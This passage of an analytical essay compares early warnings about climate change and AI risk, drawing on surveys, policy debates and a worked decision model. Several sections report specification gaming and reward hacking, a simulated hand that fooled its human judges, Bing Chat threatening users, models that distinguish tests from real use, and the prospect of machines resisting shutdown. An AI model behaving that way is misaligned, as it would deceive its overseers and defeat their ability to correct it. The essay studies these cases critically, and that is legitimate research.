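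The forecasts of dates were much weaker evidence. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 20 years. Other respondents, whom the team first asked about a series of particular jobs, gave a 0.01 per cent chance that machines could do all jobs by then. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. The researchers also expected it to take about 34 years for a program to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human had scored 90.

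Expertise in building AI was thus a poor guide to its pace, and may have been no better a guide to its dangers. Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts" on safety, since someone who knows all about cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He has a point, but people usually go into safety research because they are already worried, so polling only them would have biased the result the other way. A poll is useful for measuring how far an argument has spread among people equipped to criticise it, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct. Meteorologists polled in 1940 would probably have rejected Callendar's argument that carbon dioxide was warming the climate by a large majority, even though later evidence supported it.

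### Small experiments

Many machine-learning researchers found it easier to engage with problems they could reproduce. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set superintelligence aside because discussing extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

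- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Oversight: it cannot ask about every object, and might treat a stray phone like a sweet wrapper.
- Exploration: while trying out mopping techniques it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

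"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explained why the obvious ways to stop a robot from breaking a vase as it works fail. Designers could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would resist changes that people made. They could instead penalise it for having influence, using a standard measure of how many different outcomes its actions can select. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for almost nothing, because it has only two positions. The robot might even break the vase to remove its ability to break it later. A student could turn any of these problems into an experiment and a paper.

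Other researchers had encountered real cases for years. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind gathered scattered reports into a single list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which she limited to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that were merely poor. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compared such behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework to get a good mark.

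In 2017, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated hand to grasp a ball by having people judge short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball.

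These experiments made the subject respectable because people could find them interesting without believing in superintelligence. Sceptics could rerun them, and the results addressed the complaint about data for at least one part of the argument. Like the *CoastRunners* boat, the experiments were precursors, and they were good evidence that competent designers write objectives with loopholes.

These examples were much weaker evidence of catastrophe. Krakovna's list did not record how many systems had been trained without such faults, so it could not show how often training goes wrong in this way. The designers usually noticed the fault and corrected it, as critics of the warnings said they would, and none of the programs tried to prevent the correction. The hand that fooled its judges comes closest to Bostrom's fear of a machine that behaves well under observation, but it had no concept of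 an observer. Training had favoured whatever movements people approved of. Climate scientists could calculate a planet's warming from laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, but AI researchers had no comparable way to derive a loss of human control from a program that turned a block upside down. Amodei and colleagues mentioned only in passing the problem of machines that resist being switched off.

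### What researchers said when somebody asked them

Polls recorded what researchers thought but seldom why. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used. The interviews predate the release of ChatGPT that November, so the answers come from a field that has since changed a great deal.

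Gates presented the two parts of the argument separately. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Opinion was also divided on the second part, that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Those who rejected it mostly said that designers would not build a system with that incentive, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Critics since Samuel had relied on much the same confidence in engineers.

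About three-quarters of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the field's name for getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for it. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that many researchers had never encountered the argument, rather than rejected it. But Gates supported safety work and presented the case sympathetically, and an hour with a sceptic might have had lasting effects too. Gates also did not ask everyone every question, and one person classified most of the answers.

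Later that year Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to the subject. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They rated essays by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest, followed by Gates's own talk about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. Russell's short essay ranked in the middle. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on machines that seek power ranked last, although people already worried about AI admired it. Participants complained about philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for something "realistic", with empirical evidence.

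*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* used a small sample, and the gap between its top two materials could easily have been due to chance. Commenters saw a more serious problem in the winning essays, which barely mention catastrophe. Researchers may have preferred them for making a milder claim rather than for arguing the same claim better. One commenter also suspected that participants were responding to the writers' standing, and would have called the same sentences speculative if a stranger had written them. Nobody tested this by swapping the names, though it would have been easy.

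### Better machines

Advances in AI capability persuaded more influential people than any essay did. In 2015 Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that found the warnings too alarmist, listed his reasons for taking the subject more seriously. The main one was that after more than fifty years machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply perception. In his view, even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, had driven "blind". By 2015 researchers could connect those methods to programs that recognised objects and speech.

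Selman also attributed the improvement to more data and computing power. The central ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more of both, which companies such as Google and Facebook were now supplying on a scale new to the field. He still saw large gaps in programs' understanding of language. When people read that a ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, they know at once that "it" means the table, but programs of the time did not. He also reported that researchers did not agree on what to do.

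None of his reasons involved a machine that had hurt anyone or resisted correction, but it was sensible to be persuaded by them. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human-level machines within 40 years at 5 per cent, and the chance that such machines would escape control at 10 per cent. The chance of both is 0.5 per cent. If progress raises the first figure to 50 per cent, the chance of both rises to 5 per cent, even though the researcher has learned nothing about control. Progress therefore gave people much more reason to reconsider if their main objection was that the danger was too far off, as Ng's was, than if they thought machines would be easy to control.

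Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds in much this way. With LeCun they had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2015 Hinton told the *New Yorker* that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about the long run, but he did not expect human-level machines before 2070. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. The latest language models had surprised him, and he had come to suspect that their way of learning was better than the brain's, partly because thousands of copies can share what each one learns.

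According to one colleague, Bengio at first thought the concern was nonsense, and then that it was valid but not pressing. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but that systems like ChatGPT had led them to think it might take a few years or decades. In May of that year, both men had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

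They did this before anyone had observed harm of the kind they feared, and three years before the incidents of 2026. LeCun had watched the same progress but was not persuaded. He did not believe that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and he expected people to be able to design safe machines. Better programs could not show whether he was right about safe design, so people who agreed about what the programs could do still disagreed about the danger.

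### Surveys since ChatGPT

Grace and a larger team repeated their survey in 2023, and 2,778 researchers replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, but the share who wanted safety research to have higher priority had risen from 48 to about 70 per cent. The comparison is not exact because the team had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, as Grace explains in *FAQ*. She also mentions a newer survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53 per cent more respondents but a response rate of only 4 per cent.

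For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies, or about 10 per cent. Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, 42 per cent that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and about a third that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

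In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the incentive to keep control, or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents knew least about such ideas, and Field concludes that better explanation should come first. That might help, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came through a fellowship in AI safety, which by itself would produce some of the pattern. The response rate was also only 10 per cent, too low to infer much about the field as a whole.

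### Harms that people could already see

Researchers who dismissed the larger warning were often willing to discuss more immediate harms. Littman, one of the four sceptics Naam quoted, said that worries about trading programs crashing the economy or power grids overreacting should play "a central role" in developing new ideas. He called it unrealistic to predict that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. According to Conitzer, the field was more comfortable at the Phoenix conference discussing autonomous weapons and unemployment, which were concrete. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed said they would need to see examples in current systems before they became interested in working on alignment.

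Biased algorithms met that demand. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries. The programs misclassified up to 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test that August, all three companies had substantially cut their errors for darker-skinned women. In May 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.

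People did not need a theory of future machines to follow Buolamwini and Gebru's work. The photographs were real, anyone with access to the programs could repeat the test, and the companies could see what to fix. Visible damage had also helped Bryson's warning about dust, but he had not shown that dust caused the droughts, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had measured the fault in the programs themselves. Their work deserved its quick reception, but it offered little evidence about whether a much more capable machine would resist correction.

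Even warnings about visible harms were not always well received. Gebru later co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics, and she left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

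## Does the absence of harm justify waiting?

Buolamwini and Gebru gave companies a measured fault to correct. People who warned about carbon dioxide or advanced AI had no damage to measure, and critics often advised waiting until there was some. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has seen the harm.
2. If the danger is real, harm will show itself in time.
3. Action taken then will still work.
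4. So costly action should wait.

Waiting for harm before acting is sensible for many hazards. A council can wait for a few minor collisions at a new road junction before paying for traffic lights, because minor collisions usually come before fatal ones and the lights work as well if installed in the third year as in the first. But waiting is unwise if the first visible damage comes late or the remedy takes decades.

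### Press's memo to Carter

Frank Press, a geophysicist and President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, addressed most of this argument on one page. In *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*, Press (1977) told Carter on 7 July that carbon dioxide was 12 per cent above its pre-industrial level. Within 60 years, he wrote, it might reach 1.5 to 2 times that level and warm the world by 0.5 to 5 °C. A rise of 5 °C would exceed the normal temperature difference between an ice age and a warm period, which usually takes tens of thousands of years to develop. Large-scale crop failures might follow.

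Press did not expect the effects to become evident until shortly after 2000. He thought the matter urgent because the country could not change fuels quickly once the effects appeared, and "the situation could grow out of control" before other energy sources made a difference. He added that the gas would take a thousand years to dissipate naturally, even after people had sharply cut their use of fossil fuels.

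Yet Press concluded that the state of knowledge "does not justify emergency action" to limit fossil fuels in the near term. He called for a response "neither complacent nor panicky", and proposed energy conservation, readiness to use more nuclear power, and a national programme of climate research. He also wanted research on solar and plant-based energy, as insurance against relying too heavily on nuclear power.

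James Schlesinger, who became the first US energy secretary that August, attached a note to Press's memo. CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* quotes him as saying the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives". Both men opposed emergency measures, but Schlesinger's objection also covered planning and research into other fuels, which Press had proposed *because* the danger was uncertain.

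Pattee (2022) brought the memo to wide attention in a *Guardian* story, reprinted in *Deceleration*, and wrote that Carter seems to have followed Schlesinger's advice. Scientific uncertainty was only part of the reason. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, recalled that the administration wanted alternative energy but also more American oil, because the 1973 oil crisis had shown the danger of depending on foreign supplies.

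Press's projection for carbon dioxide has held up well. The concentration in 2026 is 430 parts per million, according to All Our Yesterdays' *July 7, 1979* (2026), a post that misdates the memo by two years. That is about 1.5 times the pre-industrial level of 280, and eleven of Press's 60 years remain. Bradley (2025), writing on a free-market energy blog, puts the warming since the memo at about 0.8 °C and expects roughly 1 °C by 2037, about a third of the midpoint of Press's temperature range. He concludes that it was a good thing Carter did not act. He is right that the top of that range, 5 °C by 2037, now looks out of reach, and Press did not say how likely it was. But 1 °C is within the range, and Press had not asked for the kind of drastic action that only the highest figure could justify.

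### What an unbroken record shows

In 1977 nobody had seen harm from carbon dioxide, and before 2022 nobody had seen a machine cause catastrophe by escaping control. The absence of harm is reassuring only if harm would probably have appeared by then had the warning been right. Press expected no evident effects for more than twenty years, so both he and a sceptic would have predicted no visible harm by 1977, and its absence gave nobody a reason to prefer one view to the other. The same was true of AI while programs were too limited to understand that they could be switched off, let alone prevent it.

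*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. The nine flights were some evidence of safety, but less than they seemed, because a craft with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine of them 39 per cent of the time. There had been no comparable trials for carbon dioxide, because no human society had ever lived with twice the pre-industrial concentration.

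Richard Clarke, once the chief counter-terrorism adviser on the US National Security Council, uses the term "first occurrence syndrome" for discounting a danger because it has never happened before. His example in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* is New Orleans, where experts had warned of flooding before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The city had never flooded that badly, and people found it easier to imagine that the future would stay within the bounds of the past.

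Clarke's term describes a real mistake, but most disasters that have never happened will not happen next year either, and the lack of a precedent is not evidence that a warning is correct. At the same event, Clarke said the sea might rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's main projections at the time were for a rise of about a metre or less by 2100.

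Harms that people can already see also compete with predicted ones for money and attention. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), the US government created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when voters were angry about filthy rivers and city smog, and gave it little money for global warming research. Jack Lienke, who has written a book on American air pollution law, finds it unsurprising that legislators cared more about sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide than about a distant threat, because Americans were still dying in episodes of trapped pollution. It is hard to call that a mistake, since the laws reduced smog that was killing people.

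But Congress did sometimes act before anyone had seen harm. In 1974 two scientists worked out that CFCs, gases used in spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and cause more skin cancer. The chemical industry denied any risk. Weart reports that citizens boycotted spray cans and wrote to their representatives, and in 1977 Congress added restrictions on the gases to the Clean Air Act, though nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs. Replacing the gas in spray cans cost very little compared with replacing coal and oil, which probably explains much of the difference in how Congress treated the two warnings.

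### Would harm show itself in time?

If the theory was right, carbon dioxide would eventually cause visible damage, but the oceans delay the warming and the gas stays in the air for centuries. By the time people could see the damage, they would already have built the power stations and cars that would add to it.

In 1976 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell called the theories of climatic change bewildering. But two years later he told a conference in Ontario that the world could not wait for proof, because by the time proof came it would be too late to avoid drastic consequences, according to *Carbon dioxide controversy*, a summary of newspaper reports from 1978.

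His colleague William Elliott expected the world to wait anyway. In a 1977 letter he wrote that the predictions rested on computer simulations and would "always be suspect" until observations confirmed them. He doubted that anyone could persuade people to live less well to avoid a few degrees of warming in 50 years, and he expected no politician to support measures that disrupted the economy as badly as the warming might. The American Institute of Physics' *Initial Conditions Episode 3* (2022), which prints the letter, notes that scientists who held such views usually shared them with each other and seldom with policymakers.

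Waiting for evidence makes sense only if somebody is collecting it. Elliott helped organise a programme at the Department of Energy that funded research on carbon dioxide and its effects. In 1981 the Reagan administration cut the programme's budget. The programme abruptly ended its partnership with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had just begun planning a report on the social and economic hazards of warming. Anyone who thought the implications were still too uncertain to act on should have wanted that report.

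Some faults in AI do appear early. Badly stated objectives caused trouble in programs as simple as a boat-racing game, so designers had years of low-stakes warnings about them. Resistance to human control is less certain to appear first in a mild form that people could recognise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This claim is weaker than Bostrom's, since a model can behave differently in a test without concealing any aim, but it still makes passing a test less reassuring.

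Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The threats did no direct damage, so they were the sort of early warning that a policy of waiting depends on. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. They also quote a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later count against them in court. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records of danger to share.

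### Would late action still work?

In 1977 P. C. White, an official at the federal energy research agency, promised that "if the CO2 problem looks big enough, we'll make changes—and fast". But that summer the National Academy of Sciences concluded from history that replacing one major source of energy with another takes "several decades". If the Academy was right, a government that started the switch in 2000, when Press expected the effects to become evident, could not expect to complete it before about 2030.

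Climate Files describes an early meeting of American experts on carbon dioxide policy. They disagreed about how likely dramatic effects were, when they might come and how much carbon dioxide would cause them, but nobody denied that the effects could be "cataclysmic". David Rose of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said there were "big implications" if the shift to other fuels came late. His point did not depend on who was right, because replacing power stations takes about as long whether or not the climate is sensitive to carbon dioxide.

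A good argument for waiting is that it can make action cheaper. Solar panels cost more than a hundred times as much per watt in 1977 as they do now, so a crash programme to install them then would have wasted a great deal of money. The price fell because governments paid for research and subsidised early buyers, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more. This supports Press's proposal to fund solar research early and postpone the emergency measures, but it does not support doing nothing.

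How quickly people could respond to dangerous AI depends on what they need to do. They can switch off a machine in a moment, unless the machine has prevented it. But once a developer has published a model for download, nobody can recall the copies, and in that respect the model resembles carbon dioxide already in the air.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there will usually be time to notice problems with AI before it does serious damage. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organisations adopt AI decades after its invention where mistakes are dangerous. Many such organisations still use simple statistical methods. If AI can do serious damage only after hospitals or power companies give it control, their caution provides that time.

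Their own example shows a limit to this argument. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's internal tests. Although the tool was simple, hospitals adopted it before anyone discovered that it missed two thirds of cases in practice. People have also adopted chatbots much faster than the older tools. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

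Acting late also requires someone to be ready to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the leading developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and limits on release and use, and neglect coordinating a response if prevention fails. He argues that everybody benefits from a robust system but only the few who build it bear the cost, so they build too little. Nuclear safety and pandemic planning have similar problems, and he suggests borrowing their remedies, such as shared protocols and permanent bodies that can coordinate in an emergency.

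### False alarms and missed warnings

At a 1972 symposium at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the ecologists William Reiners and Jerry Olson disagreed about what was "conservative." Reiners had discussed the carbon held in dead plants and soil in *Terrestrial Detritus and the Carbon Cycle*. Olson suggested afterwards that the question of whether people could affect the cycle had already been answered, even if the exact figures changed. He asked what to study next about the human decisions and policies involved.

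Reiners answered that he was "hesitant to say how serious all these things are" until he had better information. Olson thought waiting was the less cautious course.

Reiners was being conservative about what he claimed, while Olson wanted people to be conservative about what they did to the planet. These attitudes are compatible, because a scientist can say that nobody knows how serious a change is and also that people should slow it down until its seriousness is known.

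Anyone who responds to warnings can make two kinds of mistake: acting on a false warning or failing to act on a correct one. Demanding more evidence makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. Suppose that 10 of 100 warnings are correct. An official who acts on fairly weak evidence might respond to 9 of the correct warnings and 30 of the 90 false ones. If the official demanded strong evidence, those numbers might fall to 4 and 2. The official would then act on 28 fewer false warnings but miss 5 more correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

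Scientists have good reason to demand strong evidence. In many fields they conventionally accept an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than one time in twenty. Other researchers build on accepted findings, so a false one can waste years of work, while a real effect missed this year can usually be found next year. Governments often cannot try again. They also cannot suspend judgement as scientists can, because factories and power stations keep adding carbon dioxide while officials decide.

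S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regret helping the company delay action on smoking. Casper and colleagues quote his later view that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because such demands can also stop governments from banning harmless things. But he was right that proof is the wrong test for a decision. The decision should depend on whether the danger is likely enough to justify acting, given what could be lost by acting or by waiting.

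### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a probability p = 0.1 of being real and will cause a loss of L = 100 if it is. Action costs C = 3. Early action averts a share e₁ = 0.8 of the loss. People who wait learn for certain whether the danger is real and act only if it is, but action then averts a smaller share, e₂.

| | Cost if the danger is real (10%) | Cost if it is not (90%) | Average cost |
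|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Wait, and late action averts 30% | 3 + 70 = 73 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Wait, and late action averts 70% | 3 + 30 = 33 | 0 | 3.3 |

The danger is equally likely in both cases, and nobody has seen any harm in either. Acting early is better than waiting in one case and worse in the other only because late action works less well in the first.

The general rule follows from comparing the averages. Early action costs C + pL(1 − e₁), and waiting costs pC + pL(1 − e₂). Early action is therefore cheaper when

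C + pL(1 − e₁) < pC + pL(1 − e₂),

which simplifies to

C(1 − p) < pL(e₁ − e₂).

The left side is the cost of action multiplied by the chance that it proves unnecessary. The right side is the extra loss people avoid, on average, by acting early instead of late. In the example, the left side is 2.7. The right side is 5 if late action averts 30 per cent of the loss, and 1 if it averts 70 per cent. The two sides are equal when late action averts 53 per cent.

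Early action can be the right choice even if it will prove unnecessary nine times in ten, just as a household that buys fire insurance has not made a mistake if it never has a fire.

The example simplifies by assuming that waiting reveals the truth, that the burden of acting stays the same over time, and that the action itself does no harm. The last assumption is doubtful if a rule drives research into secrecy or people switch to a more dangerous fuel.

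It also offers only two choices, and Press had recommended something in between. Suppose people spend 0.5 now on research and preparation, and this raises the share of the loss that late action can avert from 30 to 70 per cent. The average cost of waiting, including the preparation, then falls from 7.3 to 3.8, which is less than the 5 for acting at once. Nobody knows whether Press's research would have achieved as much for so little. But he could consistently oppose emergency action and still want Carter to begin preparing, whereas under Schlesinger's note Carter would have waited without preparing.

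### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI, because the technology is improving quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report, which has over 100 contributing experts, makes no specific policy recommendations, but it distinguishes risks that have already caused documented harm from others that remain uncertain but could be severe.

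In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. This was true, but if models of that period were too weak to cause mass casualties, the lack of evidence was little guide to whether later models could.

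Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but object to demanding too much of it before acting. They point out that companies decide what to disclose, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and the industry funds much of the research. Their remedy depends on distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require labels, because labels produce information.

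They list 15 rules of this kind, and in February 2025 they compared how many of them seven jurisdictions had adopted. The rules would, for example, require developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down, and would give legal protection to employees who expose violations. The European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

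The distinction is useful, and process rules look a lot like the cheap preparation in the worked example, but the case for them depends on their being cheap too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms, which is plausible for registration. They give no cost figures for the more demanding rules, such as independent outside assessments, though they note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work.

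Casper and colleagues are also somewhat hard on their opponents. They suggest that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, and note that five of the seventeen people who wrote one such appeal had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are relevant, but the group asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues take a similar position when they accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules.

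Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step, the choice of a value for p, because they think putting a number on AI risk mostly makes speculation look like measurement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they concede that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late. But they point out that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much on the risk of alien invasion.

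The worked example supports them on this. If late action averts 30 per cent of the loss, the rule favours waiting at p = 0.05 and early action at p = 0.06, and no survey of researchers is precise enough to distinguish those two figures. The problem remains if the loss is larger. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, early action is better whenever p exceeds about 0.0006, and someone could claim a probability that high for a great many imagined disasters.

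Aryeh Englander replied, in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call it low either. He pointed out that the essay, despite its skepticism about forecasts, confidently describes restrictive policies as "likely to increase" the risk. He agreed with the essay that governments should prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. Cheap measures that make late action more effective fit that description fairly well, because little is lost if the danger is imaginary.

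Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose concentrating on such measures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand harm from them. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended research, to get early warning of self-improving AI. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents.

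Resilience in this sense raises e₂, the share of the loss that people can avert after trouble starts. It works well against harms that come as a series of separate events, such as cyberattacks, because defenders learn from each one what to repair. It works much less well against the danger that worried Bostrom, a machine that could prevent people from correcting it. In that case e₂ might stay close to zero however well people had prepared, and only earlier action would help. Kapoor and colleagues treat making models safe as one defence among several, so they do not rely on resilience alone. How much of the effort resilience deserves depends on the probability of an unrecoverable failure, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

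People who disagree about that probability often support the same next steps. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expected superintelligent machines within a few years jointly endorsed transparency from developers, independent audits and better government tracking of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to obtain more reporting from the leading developers, so that scientists have information to study.

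They may still disagree about whether these steps are fast enough. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now heads the AI company Anthropic, also favours starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he expects very powerful AI within a year or two, and that governments move slowly. The objection is sound if his timetable is right, because if a transparency law takes two years to produce useful reports and stricter laws take two more to draft, this approach does little about AI that arrives next year.

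One way to shorten the delay is to agree in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules and what those rules would be. Mengesha's proposals include such commitments. In 1977 White promised to make changes "and fast", but he did not say how big the carbon dioxide problem would have to look or what the government would then do.

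## Does early dismissal say anything about whether a warning is right?

Whether to act or wait depends partly on how likely a danger is, and for advanced AI nobody can measure that. Some people look for a clue in how earlier audiences treated the warnings. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People dismissed the early warnings about carbon dioxide.
2. Those warnings proved right.
3. People also dismissed the early warnings about AI.
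4. So the AI warnings are probably right too.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben comes close to making this argument. He published *The End of Nature*, an early popular book on global warming, in 1989, and in May 2023 he signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction as Hinton and Bengio. He told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that people had ignored the first warnings about the climate and would be wise to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". In a 2019 Scientific American interview, *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he answered the charge of alarmism by saying that people had made the same charge about climate change for years, and that he wished they had been right.

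McKibben doesn't take step 4, though. He said in the same interview that the disaster scenarios for AI might or might not be true, and he worried more that machines working exactly as intended would leave people without a purpose. He also told Democracy Now! that the debate over human genetic engineering was about where the climate debate had been 30 years earlier. A precedent that applies so easily to any new technology is a fair reason to examine AI, but not a particular reason to think AI will escape control.

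Others accept the parallel but draw the opposite conclusion. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and compared them to the "Global Warming Scam", according to a BBC report quoted in Sinclair's *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (2026). The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes the case at more length in *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*. The article says McKibben raised both alarms. It argues that readers should distrust the AI alarm because climate catastrophe has repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted.

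This is the popular argument with step 2 reversed. Both versions make a person's view of AI depend on a view of climate science, although atmospheric warming has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. A record of failed forecasts does count against a forecaster, as the Dossier says. But McKibben was reporting other people's work on both subjects, and Wiener, Good, Bostrom and Russell did not base their argument about AI on climate science. Even if McKibben had been wrong about the climate, that would be no evidence against their argument.

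### Which warnings people remember

Because the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, people still tell the story of the engineers who had warned about its seals. Far fewer remember the 2008 lawsuit in Hawaii that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, on the grounds that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists dismissed the danger, and the machine started up without any such disaster.

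People also misremember the warnings they heeded. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong that day, so many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

| | Sound warning | Unsound warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | A disaster makes it famous | Usually forgotten |
| Heeded | No disaster, so it may look like a false alarm | People may remember it as a panic |

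Anyone who tries to recall dismissed warnings will therefore remember mostly sound ones. Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a post on a professional investor's blog, gives an example from finance. One analyst correctly predicted that the bank Citigroup would come close to collapse in 2008, but thousands of people with similar skills are always warning about some company. The investor ignores most of them because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

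### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are sound, so that a warning picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Audiences dismiss 80 per cent of the sound warnings and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. They therefore dismiss 80 sound warnings and 810 unsound ones, and the chance that a dismissed warning is right is

80 / (80 + 810) ≈ 9%.

Dismissal has slightly lowered the estimated chance that a warning is right. A warning that audiences took seriously would have an 18 per cent chance of being right, since 20 sound and 90 unsound warnings were not dismissed.

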